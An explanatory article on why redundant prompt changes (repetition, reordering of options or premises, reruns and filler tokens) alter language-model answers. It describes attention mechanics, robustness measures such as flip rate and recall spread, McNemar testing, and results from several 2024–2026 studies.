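# Why repeating, reordering or rerunning a prompt changes a language model's answers, and what that shows about robustness

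## How a language model reads a prompt, and how changes in its answers are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a user types a prompt, the model produces a continuation, which the user reads as the answer. That answer often depends on more than what the prompt asks. The same model can choose one option in a multiple-choice question and a different one after an experimenter pastes the question in twice, lists the options in another order, or sends the same text again.

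These are *redundant changes*, meaning changes to the input, or reruns of it, that add no information and leave the correct answer the same. They matter when judging how far to trust a test of a model. Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) points out that a multiple-choice benchmark assumes a model's choice depends on the content of the options and not on their position.

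### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are roughly one token each. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title by Einstein that becomes 27 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of about a dozen to a hundred *layers*. Each layer updates the list at every token's position. The list at a given position after a given layer is a *hidden state*, and it holds what the model has computed so far about that token in its context.

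Only one component of a layer, *attention*, moves information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give the steps. From the hidden state at each position the layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer compares the query at i with the key at each position j and obtains a score, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the two lists. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

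aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, taken over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i means that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a rule called *causal attention*. Programmers enforce it by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. The rule is needed because developers train these networks to predict the next token, and the training would be pointless if the network already had access to that token. Most language models today follow this rule, though some also let tokens draw on later ones.

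In one sentence from the textbook, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the word "it" refers to the chicken. Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" refer to the road. But a causal model computes identical hidden states for "it" in both sentences, because "it" comes before the word that differs. Later tokens can use those hidden states but cannot revise them.

Later tokens can't alter earlier positions, so the model needs to compute each token's keys and values only once. It stores them in memory, in the *KV cache*. While reading the prompt, the model processes all the tokens in parallel and fills the cache. Generating the answer is slower because the model produces one token at a time, appending each to the text and storing its keys and values, until it produces a token that marks the end. An extra hundred tokens of prompt therefore usually adds far less time than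 an extra hundred tokens of answer.

In each round, the network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It controls how random the draw is by dividing the scores by a setting called *temperature* before applying softmax. Another chapter of the textbook, *Large Language Models*, gives an example with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". At temperature 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. These change to 0.59 and 0.32 at temperature 0.5, and to 0.95 and 0.05 at 0.1. Temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. On hosted services the output can still vary, mainly because the number of requests a server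 processes together changes with its load, according to a 2025 Thinking Machines analysis quoted by Willison (2025).

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to do it by default. The model generates the reasoning in the same way as the answer. Each reasoning token comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, and the answer can then draw on the reasoning.

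### One question, three redundant changes

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, use a school chemistry question as an illustration. In shortened form it runs:

Which of these is a mixture and not a compound?
A. air
B. salt
C. water
D. ammonia

The correct answer is air, which is option A. *Prompt repetition* gives the model the full question, including its four options, twice before it answers. *Reordering* keeps a single copy and moves its parts around. An experimenter might put the options before the question, or rotate them so that ammonia becomes A, air B, salt C and water D. Air is still correct after the rotation, but its letter is now B. Researchers therefore compare the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, because a model that replies "A" to both versions has switched from air to ammonia. *Resampling* runs the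 identical prompt again and draws a new output.

Some reorderings change the question itself. If option D were "all of the above", moving it to the top would leave nothing above it, and the question might no longer have a correct answer. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 78 questions with an option of this type among 1,140 sampled from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects. An experimenter who rotates the options in every question will blame the model for some changes that come from a damaged question. In other tasks, the answer depends on the order. Leviathan and colleagues also give models a list of 50 names and ask for the 25th. Shuffling that list changes the right answer, but repeating the whole prompt does not.

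Repeating a prompt adds no new content, but under causal attention the model processes the two copies differently. In the first copy of the chemistry question, "mixture" comes before the options, so its hidden states cannot reflect air, salt, water or ammonia. The hidden states for "air" can reflect the question but not the other three options. In the second copy, "mixture" can draw on all four options from the first copy, and "air" can draw on the earlier "salt", "water" and "ammonia". Leviathan and colleagues say they tried repetition because it lets each token of the prompt draw on every other. Only the second copy gains from this, because the hidden states of the first copy are the same as they would have been without a second.

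Even with a single copy of the prompt, the last token before the answer can draw on the entire prompt. However, the network computes the hidden state at each earlier position without using anything that follows it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) studies a more extreme case, reading-comprehension prompts that place the answer options before the passage. The hidden states of those options contain no information from the passage. Repeating the options after the passage gives the model a second set of hidden states that can include that information.

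A second copy of a prompt is also highly predictable. Language models contain attention components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In the second copy, nearly every token has an earlier match.

### Counting the changes

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The simplest way to measure the effect of redundant changes is the *accuracy spread*, the highest accuracy across the versions of a prompt minus the lowest. A model that scores 84% with one order of options and 79% with another has a spread of 5 percentage points.

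This measure can miss changes because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in two versions. It gets 70 right both times and 10 wrong both times, while 10 go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy is 80% in each version and the spread is zero, yet correctness changed on 20 questions. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar result from a rerun. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which tests agents that fill out forms, also notes that the variance of its scores understates how many cases change outcome between repeats.

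The *flip rate* avoids the cancellation. It is the share of questions on which the chosen answer differs across versions of the prompt or across runs:

flip rate = (questions whose chosen answer is not the same every time) / (all questions)

In the example, the flip rate is at least 20%. It may be higher, because a model can also switch from one wrong option to another. If the answer changed from "water" to "ammonia" on 4 of the 10 questions that the model got wrong twice, the flip rate is 24%. Computing the flip rate doesn't require an answer key, so it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that answered "salt" every time would have a flip rate of 0% even though all its answers were wrong.

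Ok and colleagues prove two relations between flip rate and accuracy for tests that try every rotation of the options. First, the accuracies under any two rotations differ by at most the flip rate, since a question with a stable answer is either right in both or wrong in both. Second, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the average accuracy, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 20% of them. Strong models will have lower flip rates than weak ones partly because of this limit.

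Flip rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the rate can rise but not fall as an experimenter adds versions of a prompt. A flip rate over all 24 orders of four options will be at least as high as one over four rotations. Some flips would also have happened if the same prompt had been rerun. Hanna and Feng ran their models at temperature zero, but they concede that randomness at the provider may account for part of what they counted as sensitivity to order.

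A model may flip in all directions or lean towards one letter, and the flip rate does not distinguish the two. The usual measure of a lean is the *recall spread* (RStd), the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the positions in which the correct option can stand. Suppose accuracy is 90% when the correct option is at A, 80% at B, 80% at C and 70% at D. The mean is 80, the deviations are 10, 0, 0 and −10, and the recall spread is √(200/4), or about 7.1 points. Ok and colleagues show that under a full set of rotations this number is a product:

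recall spread = flip rate × (standard deviation of accuracy by position, among the flipping questions only)

The figures above could come from a model that is always right on 60 questions, always wrong in the same way on 10, and flips on 30. Of those 30, it gets all 30 right when the answer is at A, 20 at B, 20 at C and 10 at D. The standard deviation of recall across the four letters on these questions is 23.6 points, and 0.30 × 23.6 gives 7.1 again. If the model got the same number of the 30 right at every letter, the recall spread would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 30%. Hanna and Feng therefore recommend reporting both measures next to accuracy.

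The rotations matter for recall spread because, without them, each letter is the correct answer to a different set of questions, and one set may be harder. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 41 questions have "all of the above" or a similar phrase as the correct answer, and 37 of these place it at D. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini rate every option separately. Its accuracy on questions with the answer at D was 77.4%, and excluding questions whose correct answer was such a phrase raised it to 82.6%. A position effect cannot explain this difference, because the prompts contained no letters or positions.

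### Telling a real difference from chance

When accuracy rises or falls, researchers need to know whether the difference could be luck. Most use the McNemar test, which compares a model's answers to two versions of the same questions. It leaves out the questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. It then tests whether the remaining answers switched from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, more often than chance would explain.

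Suppose repeating the prompt turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. If repetition made no difference on balance, each of these 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that 40 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, in either direction, is about 0.002. This is the p-value, and so small a figure makes luck a poor explanation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this exact form of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction:

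χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 40 ≈ 9.0

In a standard table, 9.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. Leviathan and colleagues count any result with a p-value below 0.1 as a win or a loss, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

The size of the benchmark does not affect the McNemar test's p-value. If 30 answers go from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 20 points on a benchmark of 100 questions and by 0.2 points on one of 10,000, but the p-value is the same. If 10 answers change in each direction, the exact test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, even though a fifth of the answers on the 100-question benchmark changed between right and wrong. The test can therefore show that a redundant change to the prompt helps or hurts on balance, but not that a model's answers are stable.

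### Five candidate explanations

There are five main candidate explanations for why redundant changes alter answers, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

- Limits on information flow: causal attention prevents earlier tokens from drawing on later ones, so the order and number of copies determine which words can inform which.
- Extra computation: additional tokens, whatever they are, give the network more positions at which to compute before it has to answer.
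- Cues: the form of a prompt, such as a repeated request or the placing of an option, may work as a hint about what the user wants.
- Near-ties decided by chance: where two answers have almost equal probability, a slight numerical disturbance or a random draw can settle the choice.
- Scoring faults: the *harness*, the code and settings that put benchmark questions to a model and score its answers, may misread or mishandle an answer in one version and not in another.

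## Experiments that repeat the prompt or add empty tokens

Repeating a prompt lets the model process each word of the question with the whole question in context, and it also gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. *Filler tokens*, such as dots or counting, add only the extra positions, because they are unrelated to the question. If repetition helps a model and filler does not, extra computation alone cannot explain the improvement. If both help equally, the second copy may help only because it adds positions.

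### Early studies

Xu and colleagues (2024) improved models' reasoning by asking them to re-read the question, while Shaier (2024) repeated only the question part of the prompt and found no gain. Leviathan and colleagues repeat the whole prompt, including any list or set of options.

Early results with filler tokens were weaker. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews them. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with full stops and found no benefit in the commercial models of the time. Pfau and colleagues then showed that small networks can learn to use filler, but only with training data tailored to the task. Goyal and colleagues saw gains when they included special pause tokens in a model's main training, but mixed results when they added them only at a later stage. It seemed that ordinary models could not use empty tokens without special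 training.

### Doubling the whole prompt

Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025 on seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They asked the models not to reason. They used three standard multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro), two standard mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH), and two benchmarks they wrote themselves. NameIndex asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, and MiddleMatch asks which item in a list of 40 stands between two others. They ran each multiple-choice benchmark twice, once with the question before the options and once with the options first, for a total of ten tests per model and 70 in all.

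Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly lowered it in none. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question than when they came after it. On NameIndex, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. This pattern fits the information-flow explanation, because the list in NameIndex comes before the question, so the model can use the question only when processing a second copy of the names.

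Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 47 wins. At the researchers' significance threshold of 0.1, a comparison in which repetition makes no difference has a 10% chance of looking significant, split evenly between wins and losses. Over 70 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses, and it would produce no losses only about 3% of the time (0.95⁷⁰). The comparisons are not independent, since all seven models answered the same questions. This makes lopsided counts more likely than the calculation implies, but it could hardly account for the difference between 3.5 wins and 47.

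The choice of tasks matters more. Fourteen of the comparisons used the two list tasks, which the researchers designed to show what repetition can do. Another 21 put the options first, which puts a single copy of the prompt at a disadvantage. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it also won at least 12 of the other 35, which used standard benchmarks in the usual order. Chance would produce fewer than two wins there. So the effect is real on ordinary questions too, but the total number of wins is a poor measure of its size, and the most striking figure comes from a task that suits the method.

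As a control, the researchers padded each prompt with full stops to the length of the doubled version and added a note telling the model to ignore them. Accuracy did not improve, so a longer input alone was not enough to produce the gain in these models. Introducing the second copy with "Let me repeat that" did about as well as plain repetition on most tasks. So did giving three copies, which often did much better than two on the list tasks. None of these changes made the answers longer, and response times stayed about the same except for the Claude models on very long prompts.

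*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) independently tested the effect of repeating the prompt. It used 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, in 43 languages, and ran each one five times per model. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 answered 78.9% correctly when given one copy of the prompt and 84.2% when given two. On machine translations of the same questions, its accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.5%. However, each figure is based on 5,375 answers to only 25 distinct questions, so a few questions could account for much of the difference.

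In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, also without a reasoning setting, did not benefit from a second copy. It scored 87.5% with one copy and 86.6% with two. This may be because Haiku was working through the problems in its visible reply, writing about 525 tokens per answer compared with about 11 for GPT-5.1.

### Repeats and filler when the model must answer at once

To rule out reasoning of that kind, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, required models to answer immediately with only a number. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. For Claude models, Greenblatt also wrote the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the number had to come next. One problem set had 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, and the other had 907 mostly easy competition problems. In the repeat condition, the problem appeared several times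 in a row, with each copy numbered. In the filler condition, it appeared once, followed by the numbers from 1 up to some limit.

On arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 60.4% with ten, so most of the gain came from the second copy. Adding more copies, up to 40, didn't improve the score further. On the competition problems, its score rose from 45.2% to 51.2% with five copies, and to 51.0% with filler that counted to 300. The type of filler made little difference on these problems, where the model scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with placeholder Latin text.

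A smaller run on arithmetic covered 17 models, and the results varied widely. The table shows eight of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One copy | Ten copies | One copy, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
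| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, repeating the prompt helped eight of the 17 models and hurt one, GPT-5.1. One loss with a p-value of 0.04 is unremarkable among 17 tests. The other eight models showed no clear change, and small samples don't explain this as they would a result just short of the threshold. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, the differences are under a point.

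Filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 nearly as much as repeats did, which suggests that most of its gain on arithmetic came from the extra positions. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats and only 1.2 from filler, so the content of the copies seems to matter for that model. Greenblatt found that the two methods generally helped the strongest Claude models about equally, while repeats helped weaker models more than filler did.

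Gemini 3 Pro had the oddest results. On arithmetic, repeats raised its score by 15 points and filler lowered it by 21. But on the competition problems, filler that counted to 300 raised its score from 46.1% to 53.3%, so filler does not hurt this model's performance in general. Greenblatt does not explain the drop on arithmetic.

These results are also hard to reconcile with those for doubled prompts. Leviathan and colleagues report gains for every model they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, neither of which gained from repeats on Greenblatt's arithmetic. GPT-5.1 gained five points on the PISA questions and nothing on either of Greenblatt's sets. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. Reading passages, lists and sets of options contain words whose relevance to the answer depends on later text. An arithmetic expression is short, and is hard because of the number of steps.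 A second copy of the prompt may help almost any model with the first kind of problem, but help with arithmetic only if the model can use the extra positions to calculate. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied only the type of task.

### Does the filler act as a cue?

Greenblatt's filler prompt told the model that the numbers were there to give it extra space to process the problem. A reader of the post pointed out that this sentence might do the work by itself, as a hint that the question deserved a correct answer. Greenblatt then tried several wordings with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, where the score without filler was 45.2%:

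- the original explanation, with filler: 51.1%
- no explanation, with filler: 50.4%
- an explanation that called the numbers "distractor tokens", with filler: 51.1%
- the original explanation, but no filler: 45.8%

Nearly all of the difference came from the tokens, and almost none from the instruction. This is good evidence against the cue explanation for one model on one set of problems, but the tokens themselves could still work as a cue in other models, and in at least one they do. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplications, on which it normally scores about 90%. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. With the word lists, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers, so the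 lists had changed the kind of reply it gave and not only how well it multiplied.

### Filler in newer models and other tasks

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models ten solved examples and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. On arithmetic problems modelled on Greenblatt's, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, close to the original result. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points, although the larger Gemini 3 Pro had lost 21 points on similar problems with the same filler. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on arithmetic, but four gained between 3 and 7.3 points on multiplication.

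The newest models in this group are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though newer releases had overtaken both by late 2026. Opus 4.6 has the largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the experimenters could not insert the filler into this model's reply and warn that its results may reflect selection effects. If the model follows the filler instructions more often on problems it finds easy, and only replies that follow them are counted, accuracy will rise even if the filler doesn't help. The margin of error on the 91.7% is also about twice as wide as for most other models, which suggests that it is based on fewer answers. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler, so these tasks cannot show whether filler helps it.

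Greenblatt's problems all involve arithmetic, even the competition ones, so the post doesn't show whether filler and repeats help with anything else. Brauer and colleagues tried tasks that require a model to recall facts and combine them, again with no written reasoning. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. It also raised accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions about the last letter of a name that the model first has to work out, such as the capital of an Indian state. These last-letter questions need no calculation, so the benefit extends beyond arithmetic. The largest gain came on small systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% and another open-weight model, Kimi K2, from 18% to 36%.

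In this study, filler placed before the question gave no gain, so a longer prompt is not enough. The extra positions have to come after the question, as expected with causal attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier ones. The researchers also scrambled the order of the numbers or letters in the filler, and accuracy on the Mozart type of question levelled off about ten points lower. Scrambled filler adds as many positions as ordered filler, but its disorder interferes with the network's processing.

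On one of the tasks, a small net gain hid larger changes in individual answers. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers it had to recall, filler raised its accuracy from 21% to 24%. About 9% of its answers went from wrong to right, so roughly 6% must have gone from right to wrong.

DeepSeek V3 was among the models that gained nothing from padding with full stops in Leviathan and colleagues' experiments. Differences between their prompts and those of Brauer and colleagues could explain this. Leviathan and colleagues gave no solved examples and told the model to ignore the full stops, while Brauer and colleagues gave five examples that contained filler. Examples can greatly change the effect of filler, at least in Qwen3-235B. When Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 types of filler on multiplication, the types that hurt most without examples helped most with ten. The failure of padding in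 Leviathan and colleagues' experiment shows that extra positions do not account for the gains from doubled prompts there, but it does not show that models cannot use extra positions.

### Where extra copies do harm

Repeating the prompt can lower accuracy on some standard benchmarks. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition on Qwen 2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model much smaller than most of those above. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%. Five improved, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, which rose from 47.5% to 51.0%. But accuracy fell on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3% and on MMLU-Pro from 27.8% to 27.3%. Repetition also lowered Gemma 4-E4B's accuracy on MMLU from 74.0% to 72.9%, but raised Llama 3.2-3B's from 54.1% to 54.8%.

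The fall in Qwen's MMLU score is too large to be due to chance. The benchmark has about 14,000 test questions, so a drop of 2.2 points is a net loss of about 300 correct answers. Even if every answer had switched between right and wrong, the McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.01 for that net loss, and with fewer switches the p-value would be lower. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer input may be to blame. Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the prompts in their seven benchmarks averaged only about 235 tokens, or 470 when repeated, which is still short. Repetition also helped on some much longer inputs. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, full repetition raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.2% at 4,000 tokens and from 80.0% to 82.3% at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000.

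To fix this, they propose repeating only part of the prompt. A small added network picks out the 15% of tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text, and the model receives those again after the original prompt. This gives an average of 68.3%, almost as good as a full copy, and raises MMLU to 63.2%. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens instead gave a much smaller gain, which suggests that repetition does more than give the model extra room to compute. *Lost in the Prompt Order* tested a narrower version that repeats only the answer options.

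More extreme repetition can make a model less likely to produce the repeated word later. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 open models one to 30 copies of a noun. Wang tested three of them for whether the noun would come next, and its probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a new clause followed the copies, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability of the noun after that clause rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. Every model showed a drop from its best number of copies to 30, and replacing the copies with 30 copies of an unrelated word did not produce the same pattern.

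This test differs greatly from doubling a question, because it used models with at most 14 billion parameters and concerned one word at a time. In 11 of the 13 models, the average probability peaked at three copies or more, so a second or third copy of a prompt probably still helps. The result is more a reason to doubt that 20 copies will help just because two do. Greenblatt found a mild version of the same decline with Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 6.1% on arithmetic with one copy, 7.2% with two and 5.5% with 40.

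Repeated text can also contain a wrong answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models questions, each followed by the same assertion of an answer, repeated up to 1,000 times. Only the first assertion adds a claim, so every later copy is redundant. Some answers flipped almost at once, some after many copies and some not at all. The answers that never flipped suggest that the models did not treat each copy as further evidence, since enough copies would then have changed any answer. The researchers also prove that, under idealised conditions, the hidden state behind the answer settles at a limit that depends on the question. An estimate of that limit predicted whether 1,000 copies would change the model's preference in 80 to 86% of cases on average, depending on whether the asserted answer, the original answer or neither was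 correct.

A user who repeats a prompt also repeats any mistaken suggestion in it. On this evidence, the extra copy might change some answers but not others, and the user would have no easy way to tell which.

### The cost in memory and computation

Doubling a prompt's length doubles the memory needed for its keys and values. It also requires about four times as much attention computation, because each token's query is compared with the keys of all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Other parts of the network process each token separately, so their computation only doubles, and on short prompts they account for most of the total. In tests by Widjaja and colleagues, full repetition raised the total computation for reading the prompt from 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations, a factor of about two. On prompts of many thousands of tokens, the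 factor moves towards four.

Repeating a short question adds little delay for the user, since the model reads the prompt in parallel. The delay matters for long documents, and Leviathan and colleagues note that repetition may be impossible for very long prompts. Selective repetition needs about 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation of a full copy, but it requires training a separate network for each model to select what to repeat.

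### Why the gains shrink when models reason

When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, most of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared. Repetition won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Chance would give about 1.4 wins and 1.4 losses, and would give five or more wins about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so a small benefit may remain. There is also a hint of a benefit in the PARTREP experiments, where doubling the prompt raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 87.3%, even though the model could write up to 3,000 tokens on each problem.

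Repeating the prompt helps less when a model reasons before answering, partly because the chain of thought already provides tokens, often hundreds of them, that can draw on the whole prompt. Reasoning also does much more than repetition, because each step can build on a written result. On the PISA questions, doubling the prompt raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 78.9% to 84.2%, while the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 93.7%, using about 108 tokens per answer. With reasoning on, a second copy of the prompt therefore has fewer errors left to correct.

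Reasoning models also tend to repeat the question on their own. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect openings that restate the problem, and found them in 71 to 86% of the reasoning traces that three open models produced on GSM8K. When a model restates the question, it creates a second copy, so doubling the prompt adds a third. Generating a copy takes longer than reading one, which is why Leviathan and colleagues regard repeating the prompt as a faster way to get the same effect.

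It is harder to tell whether restating the problem helps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 63.8% of problems correctly when it restated them and 57.2% when it did not, but the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty. Hao and colleagues therefore took reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, cut it off halfway, and let the model continue either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again". The model then reached the correct answer in 15.9% of cases when it continued directly and 26.2% with the inserted words. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 21.3% and 29.3%. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has had no training in reasoning, the figure was 10.6% either way.

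The phrase contains no part of the question, so this does not strictly test repetition. It works as a cue, and another phrase prompting the model to check its work might have done as well. Training experiments test repetition more directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on worked solutions either with or without an opening restatement of the problem. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 94.2% on GSM8K with the restatements and 90.8% without them. Under strict scoring, the DeepSeek model scored 78.2% with them and 80.5% without. Restating a short problem seems to help some models, but not reliably.

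With long inputs, copying from the prompt is associated with failure. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on arithmetic problems scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and measured how much of the reasoning consisted of sequences that also occur in the prompt. For three-token sequences, the share rose from 41.5% at 8,000 tokens of input to 70.8% at 64,000 in Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% in Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least.

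Copying was strongly linked to errors in DeepSeek-V3.2, the model examined most closely. At 64,000 tokens, and counting only copied runs of ten tokens, it answered 55 to 64% of problems correctly when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied text. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern persisted among problems with the same number of steps, which is evidence against problem difficulty causing both the copying and the errors. However, a model may copy because it has already lost track of the relevant facts.

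Which passages the model copies matters more than how much it copies. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it had copied more from the sentences that held the necessary facts and less from the rest, and five of six other models showed the same tendency. Fang and colleagues then trained three models with a reward for copying relevant passages and a penalty for copying irrelevant ones. Their average scores across five benchmarks were up to 4.6 points higher than those of models trained only for correct answers, and their reasoning was shorter.

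## Experiments that reorder the input

Reordering a prompt keeps its words and length the same, so extra computation cannot explain any change in the answer. Most experiments reorder either the premises of a reasoning problem or the options of a multiple-choice question. Ok and Lee reorder whole blocks of the prompt, and find that models score over 14 points higher when a reading passage comes before the answer options than when it comes after them.

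### Premises in and out of proof order

The statements "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply C in any order. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the order affects how well models prove such conclusions. The problems use made-up words, as in "If fum, then wozz". Each problem gives facts and the 4 to 12 rules the proof needs, and some add 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. The model has to write out the proof, which counts as correct only if every step is valid.

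In the *forward order*, the rules appear in the sequence in which the proof applies them. The researchers describe every other order by Kendall's tau, which checks each pair of rules against the forward order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The forward order has τ = 1, its reverse has τ = −1, and a random order usually has τ close to 0. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of the four models on problems with 12 rules, all of them relevant.

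| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (τ = 1) | 96.5 | 88.0 |
| τ = 0.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| τ = 0 | 82.0 | 65.5 |
| τ = −0.5 | 84.5 | 59.5 |
| Reversed (τ = −1) | 84.0 | 57.5 |

PaLM 2-L's accuracy was 30.5 points lower with the reversed order than with the forward one. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, lost more than 40 points in some settings. Accuracy dropped more when irrelevant rules were included.

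PaLM lost most of its points through flawed proofs, not wrong verdicts. With the rules reversed, it wrongly called the conclusion unprovable in 1.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% in the forward order. But it invented a fact in 30.0% of its proofs, up from 8.5%, and a rule in 11.5%, up from 3.0%. A test that scored only the final verdict would have found almost no effect of order on this model. It would also have been a poor test, because every conclusion in the set is provable and a model could score 100% by calling every conclusion provable. Order did affect GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts. It wrongly rejected 24.5% of conclusions in the forward order and 55.0% at τ = 0.

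Chen and colleagues suggest that the models tend to apply rules in the order listed, and that when the next rule does not apply yet, they make up the fact it needs. Causal attention could also play a part, since in the forward order each rule's hidden states can draw on the earlier rules that establish its conditions. This becomes less common as τ falls, so accuracy should fall steadily. PaLM's did, but GPT-4-turbo scored eight points higher with the rules fully reversed than at τ = 0.5. A model can still follow a reversed list in sequence, from the conclusion back to the facts, but a partly shuffled list has no such sequence.

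The same researchers rearranged the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems from GSM8K by hand, with small edits to keep the grammar correct. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In one problem, they moved the sentence "He lost 10 bills while getting home" after the description of what the man did at home, and all four models got it wrong. For GPT-4-turbo, the percentages imply that about 21 answers went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right, a difference far too large to be chance. However, the researchers chose which problems to rewrite by having a program try different orders until a model failed. The drop therefore reflects orders picked partly because they led to errors, and random reordering would probably lower accuracy less.

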